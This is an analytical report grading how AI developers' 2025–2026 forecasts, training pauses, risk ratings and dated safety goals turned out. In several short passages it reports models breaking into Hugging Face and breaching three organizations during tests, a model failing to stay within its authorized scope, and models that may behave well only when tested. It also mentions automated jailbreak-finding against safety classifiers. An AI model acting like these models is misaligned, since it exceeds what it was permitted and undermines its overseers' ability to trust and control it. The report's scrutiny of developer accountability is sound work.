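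Suppose Anthropic finishes training a model on 1 March and clears it for internal use on 5 March. Its alignment researchers could use the model from 5 March, and its capabilities researchers from 15 March. But if Anthropic didn't clear the model until 20 March, the 14-day rule would have no effect, because nobody could use the model before then.

Fourteen days is an unusually precise figure for a voluntary statement about future models, but the terms around it are looser. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, which research counts as safety work, and when training has ended, which is not obvious when post-training can go on for months. Readers of the company's blog could not check these decisions, though an embedded evaluator with good access could.

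### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy, while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI later said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had restarted that run on 28 August.

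The announcement mixed the two kinds of disclosure. It reported the two-week pause retrospectively, although that part read like news of the company's plans. The part about the hold on the largest run concerned the future. The hold lasted only ten more days, so a rival that had slowed down in response would have had little time to benefit from it.

OpenAI stopped training its latest models again in September after further incidents with its agents. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. This condition has the same form as Anthropic's for January. OpenAI names no date, and it alone decides when the condition is met.

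OpenAI could have said which safeguards it was waiting for, and how it would know that they worked, without setting a restart date. A fixed date might have tempted it to restart before the safeguards worked.

On 28 September it emerged that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned a public release in October and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

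This counts as a miss, with at least a few days' notice, only if OpenAI had told the public to expect the model in October. A date that came only from people inside the company would not be a public statement. OpenAI did launch another model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, as Radar Digital reported.

### Why the plans changed

The reasons companies give for changing their plans have shifted. Anthropic apparently gave none for Opus in 2024. OpenAI cited research progress in June 2025 and safety tests in July. Companies gave a safety or security reason for every 2026 change described here.

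No company blamed a technical failure, though Opus may have been one if Bloomberg's sources were right. It may also have been a commercial choice. OpenAI's explanation, which Altman gave in June 2025, was that the research had gone better than expected. A company might say the same if its model simply wasn't finished, and outsiders had no way to tell. No company blamed a shortage of computing power either, although the cost of running a very large model may have counted against Opus.

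The shift may have happened because the models became more dangerous or because safety became a more respectable reason for being late. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and eight table rows from two companies are too little data to tell how much each contributed. A single delay can also have several causes, and the company may mention only the one that sounds best.

The evidence for the safety reason varies by case. It is strongest for OpenAI's pause in August, because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The press reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed internal tests. Anthropic's November delay has the least outside support, since by the company's own account nothing had gone wrong. It would be expensive to move more than 100 engineers to safety work just to support a false explanation, but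 outsiders know about the move from the same essay.

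## Forecasts of what a planned model will do and how dangerous it will be

A developer can choose when to start a training run but can only predict what the finished model will be able to do. It can most reliably predict how well the model will guess the next token in a text.

### Loss, perplexity and the scaling law

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at that point is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A p of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a p of 0.1 gives 2.30. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, so an average loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens.

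The log-perplexity scores that OpenAI published in November 2026 are losses too. If the company used natural logarithms, the drop from 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.76 for the later model means that perplexity fell from about 2.5 to about 2.1. Nobody could have guessed how good the later model would be at mathematics from those two numbers alone.

Loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the relationship as

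L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the final loss and C is the computing power used in training. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, since no model can predict text perfectly.

Suppose a developer trains three small models with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² operations, and their losses are 3.00, 2.60 and 2.28. The loss fell by 0.40 and then by 0.32, so each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the term aCᵇ by 0.32/0.40 = 0.8. If C is measured in units of 10²⁰ operations, then a = 2, c = 1 and b ≈ −0.097. For a planned run of 10²⁶ operations, C is 10⁶ and the forecast loss is 2 × 0.8⁶ + 1, or about 1.52. Perplexity would fall from 9.8 for the largest of the three models to 4.6 for the planned one.

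With only three small models, a small change in one model's loss can change the forecast a lot. If the third loss had been 2.29 instead of 2.28, the forecast would have been 1.61. Developers can reduce this problem by training more small models, but they have to train them in the same way as the large one.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI fitted this formula to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It forecast GPT-4's loss shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results, and the forecast was accurate. It measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data.

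The company also forecast GPT-4's programming ability, measured by how often it would solve short problems from a test called HumanEval. It based this forecast on small models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The prediction for the third-easiest group, which OpenAI chose to show in a graph, was very accurate. The others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

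The method works only on problems that the small models sometimes solve, because otherwise there is no trend to extend. But a safety team is likely to care most about abilities that no smaller model has shown.

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, and gave a task called hindsight neglect as an example. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model is first shown examples of bets in which the good bets all won and the bad bets all lost. It is then asked whether someone was right to take a bet whose result didn't match its odds, such as a good bet that lost. Earlier models had got worse at this as they got larger, so the trend suggested GPT-4 would do badly, but it did well.

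These are some of the best forecasts any developer has documented, but OpenAI published them only alongside the results. It also chose which predictions to report and judged them itself. It wrote that it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins" and hoped other developers would do the same. It did not say that outsiders would be able to read those predictions, and it seems not to have published any before a later training run.

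### Why a low loss leaves the abilities open

Loss is an average over a whole body of text, most of which has little to do with any one task. Many tests also give credit only for a fully correct answer, so scores can stay near zero and then jump even if the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose a problem needs ten correct steps in a row and the model has the same chance of success at every step. At 50% per step, the model solves about 0.1% of such problems. At 90% it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%.

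*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) gives another reason why multiple-choice scores are erratic. They depend on how much probability the model gives to the particular wrong answers listed. A larger model may give the right answer more probability than a smaller one and still choose a wrong answer whose probability has risen even more.

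Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as the models' loss fell. On the rest, performance was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, or got worse. A seemingly minor choice, such as which text the researchers used to measure loss, could also change which of two sets of training data looked better. Lourie and colleagues drew their data from just two projects, and they suggest that better methods may overcome some of these difficulties.

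Some later predictions are more accurate. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) predicts test scores directly from computing power, without first predicting loss. It uses the formula −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is the share of correct answers, C is computing power, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. The formula was used to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times the computing power of any used for fitting. The average error over twelve tests was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network trained on the records of past models, and this change cut the average error on 66 tasks from 3.56% to 1.99%.

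There is also evidence that loss is a better guide than Lourie and colleagues found. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), test results plotted against loss fell on a single curve for models of different sizes, trained on data prepared in different ways. For the hard tests, though, the researchers measured how well the model predicted the text of the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. This measure changes gradually even while the model is still failing.

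A factor of 6.7 is also a short distance to extrapolate. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tried a factor of 1,000, and dealt with the problem of zero scores by giving the small models help. In one version, a stronger model that has the worked solution influences the small model's choice of each token, and the researchers can turn this influence up or down. With enough help, even the small models score above zero. In simplified form, the researchers fitted the curve

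accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is now the logarithm of computing power, H is the amount of help, the βs are fitted constants and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. More help and more computing power move a model along the same curve. To forecast a large model's score without help, the researchers enter its computing power and set H to zero.

A forecast made by hinting, using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, came within 3 points of the actual GSM8K score (25.9%) of a model trained with 10²³ operations. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, hinting reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

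The researchers made these forecasts when the large models already existed, so the forecasts are weaker evidence than a prediction published before a training run. Hinting also needs a test with worked solutions, so it could help a developer predict a maths score but not an ability that nobody has thought to test.

Even an accurate forecast of a model's test scores would not be enough for a developer to know how dangerous the model will be. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers, says that it is "not yet possible to reliably predict" how gains on particular benchmarks will translate into real-world abilities. It still recommends watching perplexity and test scores during training, because an unusual jump can be a reason to start more thorough tests early.

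### What reinforcement learning does to the forecast

Reinforcement learning changes the model again after pretraining, and researchers have had less practice at predicting its results. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, wrote that the field had no methods for it comparable to those for pretraining, and then proposed one. They modelled the success rate R after an amount C of reinforcement learning as

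R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling that the rate approaches, C_mid is the amount of computing power that produces half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 0.2 and has a ceiling of 0.6, its success rate will be 0.4 when the computing power, C, reaches C_mid. If B is 1, the rate will be 0.5 when C reaches three times C_mid.

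Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour) and successfully predicted the next 50,000. Such a forecast can help a company decide whether to continue a run, but it can't be made before the run starts. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. The curve's ceiling depended on technical choices too, rising from 0.52 to 0.61 when they made the calculations in the model's final layer more precise. A company that expects to improve its methods between pretraining and release therefore cannot yet know what its ceiling will be.

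The effects of training are even harder to predict outside the subject being trained. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one model got better while the other got worse.

Scores taken just before reinforcement learning can also be misleading. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) describes cases in which training a model on more passes through the same example answers raised its score before reinforcement learning but lowered its score afterward. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) proposes more specific measurements, such as whether the model ever produces a full solution in many attempts and whether it has the separate skills the solution requires.

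*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. In chess, and in a small language model trained on maths, pretraining loss was a good predictor of performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, because Shen and colleagues looked at one subject at a time, and only at subjects where a computer can check the answers, while a frontier model has to do thousands of different things.

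A developer can forecast much better once it has tried some post-training. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) covers eighteen runs on two base models and finds that separate runs on the same base model tend to fix the same problems. Models that had already been post-trained were a better guide to which problems would be fixed than anything measurable before post-training. But by the time a developer has post-trained models to examine, it has already finished pretraining.

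### How developers' own forecasts turned out

Public forecasts by companies are much less precise than those in these papers. The table lists only a few, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Anthropic's chief executive. The companies supplied most of the evidence for the outcomes.

| Statement | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI will be writing 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Almost certainly missed for the industry; disputed for Anthropic |
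| Amodei, March 2025: AI may be writing essentially all code | March 2026 | Had not happened, but "may" makes it too vague to grade |
| Amodei, March 2025: Anthropic's models may reach ASL-3 this year | End of 2025 | Anthropic added the protections in May, as a precaution |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields, with 70 or 80% confidence | 2027 to 2029 | Not yet due |
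| OpenAI, October 2025: an automated "research intern" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's definition and measurements |
| Anthropic, February 2026: automated R&D is plausible | "As soon as early 2027" | Still open |

#### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on schedule, on 6 September 2026, that it had an automated research intern "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

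By mid-August, OpenAI's coding agents were doing 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June, the agents' total had still been below the human total. People continued to set priorities and assess results, and they rarely gave agents high-level planning. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The total presumably also includes time agents spend on useless experiments.

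The agents also needed help on tasks shorter than those the definition mentions. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, according to the Ukrainian outlet irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. Tasks that take a few days probably needed more help. The figure covers only successes, so it doesn't show how often the agents failed.

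None of this shows that OpenAI's claim was false, because its definition includes human direction, which human interns also need a lot of. But the definition would fit quite a wide range of systems. Outsiders could have checked the result if OpenAI had published a list of tasks, a pass mark and a limit on human help in October 2025.

#### Amodei's forecast about code

In March 2025 Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank, that AI might be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve months. He was slightly more confident about the first date ("I think we'll be there") than the second ("we may be"), according to the transcript, CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

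He didn't say whose code he meant. The question was about employment and he was talking about programming in general, so he probably meant code across the whole industry. But in October 2025 he said the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with.

Anthropic's own later figure makes even the narrower claim doubtful. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, or accepted into its main codebase, in May 2026. "More than 80%" could mean 90%, but a company that had reached 90% would probably have said so. Amodei may have been using a different measure, since a count that included temporary scripts and abandoned experiments might give AI a larger share. But the industry as a whole had almost certainly not reached 90% by the September 2025 deadline, because a leading AI developer's figure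 was still "more than 80%" eight months later.

The forecast was still right that AI's share of coding would rise sharply. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Someone who had believed Amodei's number but doubled his timescale would have been well prepared. Amodei also said at the time that programmers would still need to specify what they wanted, make design decisions and judge whether code was secure, so he was not predicting that 90% of their work would disappear.

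#### Anthropic on automated research

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* calls it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that the company's systems could fully automate, or "otherwise dramatically accelerate", the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself.

This statement is very hard to prove wrong. If no such change happens in early 2027, it may still have been plausible beforehand, and "as soon as" gives an earliest date but no latest one. Even if research speeds up, people can disagree about whether the change is dramatic. The statement is more useful as a planning assumption, because Anthropic says it expects to have accomplished most of its safety goals by then.

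Readers could have graded the forecast if Anthropic had given a probability, such as a 20% chance that its systems would do a named set of research projects without human help by June 2027. The wording was still on the page after an October 2026 update, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic had reconsidered it or just left it there.

### Risk assessments as forecasts

When a developer assesses a model against a capability threshold, it judges whether the model has a dangerous ability, which tests can partly settle. It also judges how likely harm is once people use the model, which is a forecast even if the model is complete. Amodei said of AI models in the same 2025 interview that "you don't truly know what they're capable of" until a million people have used them.

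Companies sometimes add safeguards before they know whether a model is dangerous enough to need them. Amodei had said that Anthropic might reach ASL-3 in 2025, the level at which a model could help an unskilled person do biological or chemical weapons work that normally requires a PhD. In May of that year, Anthropic turned on the corresponding protections for Claude Opus 4, though it had not determined that the model needed them. His forecast looks good but is a little hard to grade, because the company acted on the possibility that the model had crossed the threshold.

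#### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI similarly said on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, and it began giving customers access two days later.

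As a forecast, "cannot rule out" has the same weakness as "plausible", because OpenAI would have been right whatever its later tests showed. The phrase could have meant a 10% chance or a 70% chance, and a hospital deciding whether to delay other work to repair its computer systems would want to know which. If a company used the phrase for every new model, readers would soon ignore it.

The warning was still useful, because anyone who took it seriously had almost four weeks to prepare before the model began to reach customers. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, and this sacrifice made the warning more believable.

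The warning came rather late to count as foresight, though. OpenAI had already built Astra, so the warning was about test results it did not have yet rather than a model it was planning. OpenAI's models had also broken into Hugging Face in July, so the public already had some reason to worry about their hacking abilities.

OpenAI set the threshold, assessed the model and announced the result. I would trust a company more when it finds its own model dangerous than when it finds it safe, because a finding of danger brings restrictions and bad publicity. This is only a weak rule, since a reputation for building extremely powerful models may also attract customers and investors.

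#### When a published risk rating changes

In February 2026 Anthropic judged, based on its alignment tests and how it monitored its models, that the risk of them carrying out catastrophic sabotage was "very low (though not negligible)". On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests, some of them as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

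The breaches bear on the reasons for the February rating, because if Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch them when they occurred, it was a weaker safeguard than the company had supposed. They don't show that the rating was wrong, since they were not catastrophic and very unlikely events can still happen.

Outsiders could not learn much from a long period without a catastrophe either. If the chance of one is 1% a year, five years will pass without one 95% of the time. If it is 10% a year, which few people would call very low, that will still happen 59% of the time. The Frontier Model Forum says there is no agreed method for turning test results into estimates of real-world risk, so two careful companies could give the same model different ratings.

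A change in risk ratings between successive system cards doesn't necessarily mean the earlier rating was wrong, because each card describes a particular model. If a developer rates misalignment risk (the risk that a model acts against what people intend) as "very low" in July and "low" in September, the September model may be more capable. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, so any difference between the ratings in their system cards could come from differences between the models.

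The developer may also have learned something over the summer that applies to both models, such as that its monitoring misses certain behaviour, in which case the July rating was too optimistic. Or it may have kept the same view of the risk but changed what it means by "low". A drop in the rating is just as ambiguous, because a model that has become better at recognizing tests may behave well in them and badly elsewhere.

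The developer could resolve most of this by rating the July model again in September, using the new evidence and the old definitions. If the July model's rating also rises, the first assessment was too low. If it stays the same, the newer model is riskier, but the developer has no reason to withdraw its assessment of the July model.

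## Dated safety goals and conditional promises

A developer can only guess how dangerous its next model will be, but it has much more control over whether it finishes a safety project on time. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is the best public record of such goals, because the company keeps an archive of closed goals. The record covers one company over eight months, and Anthropic judged every outcome itself.

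Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) requires the company to set "ambitious but achievable" goals, announce whether it achieves them and keep old roadmaps available. It must discuss any missed goals in a Risk Report.

### The goals set in February 2026

Anthropic began with eight goals and had closed five by 19 October. The table lists those five, along with two milestones Anthropic added in April for its "moonshot" projects, which explore unconventional ways to protect its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers.

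| Goal | Original date | Stated confidence | Changes | Anthropic's verdict | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three moonshot projects | 1 April 2026 | High | None | Completed by 2 April | Only the announcement |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | High | None | Completed 29 March | Only the announcement |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None given | None | Completed by 8 July | The published proposals |
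| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Reworded 10 July | Retired 19 October | The public text, system cards and Risk Reports |
| Find weaknesses in safeguards better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | None | Completed 6 October 2026 | Summary results |
| Phase 1 of a trial of extreme security | 15 May 2026 | None given | Moved on 5 May to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" | Only Anthropic's description |
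| Prototype of "provable inference" | 30 September 2026 | None given | Renamed in October | Achieved | Only Anthropic's description |

Three of February's goals are still open. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have a system that investigates attacks with little or no human help, and central, AI-monitored records of all its critical development work. By 1 July 2027, it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements. All three dates match those in Mowshowitz's published review of the policy, which is evidence that Anthropic has not moved them since.

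#### The security projects

One moonshot was a small trial of how Anthropic's staff would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical controls. Phase 1 was to produce an inventory of the necessary components and an initial analysis of costs and timelines. When the company postponed the work, it said it was moving the resources to its wider security programme and doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. But by October it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

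Phase 1 required only the inventory of controls and the analysis, so Anthropic's neglect of the physical controls matters less than it first appears. Anthropic reported an inventory and some tests of how much the extra security slows work down, but no overall estimate of costs and timelines, so "partly met" seems the safest grade.

The other moonshot was a method of signing a model's outputs to show which weights produced them. The check should fail if an attacker has secretly altered the model. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its live systems and reported that it had "broadly achieved the second goal in full", a phrase that leaves it unclear whether anything was missing. It also stopped calling the method "provable" because it thinks there are other ways to get high assurance. That may be sensible engineering, but it differs from the stated goal of a prototype of provable inference.

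#### Data retention and policy

Some customers have an agreement that Anthropic will not keep their data, which protects their privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic promised to write a report on this problem and, within six weeks of finishing it, either publish a new goal or announce that it wasn't setting one. On 5 May, within the six weeks, it announced that it would not set a new goal. It was already working on a major project to improve retention for some future models, and thought that internal processes would keep the work moving.

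Anthropic kept this promise, but it could have broken it only by staying silent. The reason it gave also fits a little awkwardly with its main argument for the roadmap, which is that public goals force it to get difficult work done. One of the two policy goals it added in October has the same form. By 15 January 2027, the company is to publish proposals on the pace of AI development or explain why it has decided not to.

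The policy roadmap is easier to judge because it is public. Anthropic counted its Advanced AI Framework as meeting this goal. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the framework as running from transparency rules to government authority to block dangerous deployments. That fits the February wording, which called for requirements that grow with the risk. Anthropic declared the goal complete a week after the target date and said it planned to set another policy goal, but took more than three months to set one.

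#### Claude's Constitution

Claude's Constitution sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The goal had roughly four parts, and by October the company had done some better than others.

- It reported that it had kept the public version up to date.
- It had assessed its models' alignment, using interpretability (methods for examining a model's internal workings) as well as tests of behaviour.
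- It had attacked its own alignment arguments by testing deliberately misaligned models, "though not as extensively as we had intended".
- It had checked a sample of its training data against the Constitution, but had stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that its other reviews had missed.

The check looked only for serious inconsistencies that Claude could detect, so finding none could mean either that the data was clean or that Claude was a poor judge of it. Stopping a check that finds nothing may save staff time, but a routine check could have caught problems in later data.

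Anthropic had already reworded the first part in July. Under the February version, it had 90 days from "relevant internal updates" to update the public Constitution, but the July version starts the 90 days when it deploys a model trained on the new text. Suppose the company revises the document on 1 March and first deploys a model trained on it on 1 July. On a natural reading of the February wording, it would have to publish by 30 May. Under the July wording, it has until 29 September. Anthropic called this a clarification, and tying publication to the models people use is reasonable, but the change also allows a longer delay.

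#### Finding weaknesses

Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, inputs that bypass a model's safeguards. Its goal was to build an internal method at least as good as all these participants combined. It compared an automated system with bounty programmes it ran between April and September, using eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, for a total of 24 comparisons with the best human entry. The system did better in 23 and tied in one. It took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

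This is the strongest result on the roadmap because Anthropic described the test in February, before it knew the outcome. But the goal also covered chemical weapons, and a system can beat the best entry on every question without finding as many different jailbreaks as hundreds of people do. Anthropic plans to publish a longer account but has not given a date.

### What changed between June and November

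The June copy of Anthropic's roadmap listed seven goals. The November copy lists five, because Anthropic closed four and added two on policy. Anthropic also expanded its list of security improvements to cover the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform. This makes the programme more ambitious, but a target of a "strong majority" is harder to interpret when the list changes.

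In November, Anthropic's roadmap had no dated goal for alignment. The company plans to keep the Constitution up to date "at a minimum" while it considers which goals would be most effective. Anthropic says in its policy that the roadmap will describe concrete plans for alignment, so the missing goal is a significant gap, especially since the company is still training more capable models.

Some of the text was also out of date. The November copy still mentioned the moonshots, the jailbreak work and the Constitution measures among the goals that Anthropic expected to meet before AI could automate research, although none of them was still listed as a goal. Anthropic had revised its policy's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May, but both copies of the roadmap use the February wording for it.

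A small mistake shows why outside copies matter. The June copy gave 15 September as one of the moonshot deadlines. On 29 July Anthropic corrected the date to 30 September and called the error a typo. It almost certainly was one, because the change log in the June copy already gave 30 September. But the archived version of the May goal shows only the corrected date, so someone relying on the archive alone would not know that readers had seen a different deadline for twelve weeks.

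### Strict and lenient scores

A lenient grader accepts Anthropic's revised dates and its view of what mattered. A strict grader checks whether Anthropic has shown that it did everything the original wording called for by the original date. Both take the company's factual claims as true. The strict column has two grades for Phase 1 because a revised goal counts as a new statement.

| Statement | Lenient | Strict |
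|---|---|---|
| Start moonshot projects | Met | Perhaps a day late |
| Data-retention report | Met | Met |
| Policy roadmap | Met | Perhaps a week late |
| Constitution | Met in substance | Two parts of four at most |
| Finding weaknesses | Met | Met |
| Phase 1, by 15 May | Replaced, so not counted | Missed |
| Phase 1, by 30 September | Met | Partly met |
| Provable inference | Met | Partly met |

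The lenient score is seven out of seven, and the strict score is two out of eight. Two of the strict failures are trivial and may not be failures at all, because Anthropic gave the date by which it had finished, not the exact day. With a week's grace, the strict score rises to four out of eight.

That is probably the fairest of the three scores. Anthropic disclosed the worst shortfalls itself and said in advance that it would miss the May date. But two of the goals it fully or almost fully met were to start some projects and to write an internal document. A company that picks achievable goals should achieve most of them, so even a high score would be weak evidence of how it would do with harder ones.

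Anthropic's stated confidence roughly matched the results. It was "highly confident" about starting the moonshots and writing the report, and did both on time or within a day of the deadline. It was only moderately confident about the training-data check, which it later stopped doing routinely, and the jailbreak work, which it finished early. It had also warned in February that its attacks on its own alignment arguments were not yet thorough, and that part fell short. There are far too few goals to calculate a meaningful Brier score.

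Outsiders have verified almost none of this. Anthropic's policy provides for a third-party review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic reported on a goal without checking whether the company met it. Employees may be a better check, because all full-time staff receive the unredacted roadmap and would notice a plainly false claim.

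### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can withdraw a conditional promise before the condition arises, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Dated goals don't have this weakness.

Since 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if a model reached a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, explains that the promise always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival on course to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it applied if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The clause was in a footnote, and many people believed the promise was binding.

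Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause. As far as outsiders know, Anthropic had never reached the point where that promise applied, so the right grade is "withdrawn untested". But people act on a promise like this before the condition arises. A researcher may take a job at the company because of it, or a rival may copy it. Mowshowitz wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. For them, the withdrawal did much of the harm that a broken promise would have done.

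#### The case for dropping it

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone.

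These reasons rested on the argument that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

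Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and led the rewrite, thought the old promise made honest risk assessment harder. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it would have had to slow down drastically, at great cost and, in his view, with little public benefit. Staff therefore felt pressure to conclude that models were below the threshold. He didn't think their decisions had been unreasonable, but he didn't want them working under that pressure.

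Karnofsky also argued that a company cannot know years ahead which safeguards will be worthwhile, so a rigid promise can commit it to the wrong work. He thought that if Anthropic paused alone in the political climate of early 2026, it would look alarmist and help its rivals. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment.

#### The case against

Mowshowitz replied that the old safety levels were meant to make Anthropic do what it had agreed to, even if that proved expensive, or at least admit that it hadn't. He also worried that without the promise Anthropic would not maintain the practical ability to stop.

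Williams and Freund also reacted negatively at first. They thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that a Risk Report in which Anthropic admitted to high risk would never get as much attention as a pause. They came to see the change more favourably, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They would rather a company be honest about its limits than maintain a promise it wouldn't keep.

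That is a good argument for withdrawing the promise, but it also weakens the case for relying on such promises in general. If well-informed readers never expected Anthropic to pause, they learned little from the promise about the company's future behaviour, and less informed readers were misled.

Karnofsky's point about incentives is persuasive, but the new policy has a similar problem. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. In one, it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A company that does not want to delay therefore has a reason to conclude that its rivals are close behind.

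In the other case, the developer has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has good safety measures, and it promises to match those measures or delay. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which Mowshowitz thinks is the most likely situation.

Anthropic can still pause if it wants to, and version 3.1 of its policy, from April, made this explicit, according to the company's policy history (Anthropic, 2026). In November the company postponed its next pretraining run, though no published rule required it to. So a developer may slow down without having promised to, but outsiders could not have predicted this delay from the policy. Much of the old promise's value was that it made such decisions predictable.

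### Promises by OpenAI and xAI

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a "superalignment" team to do this work. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided the promised computing power and had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, after both its leaders left.

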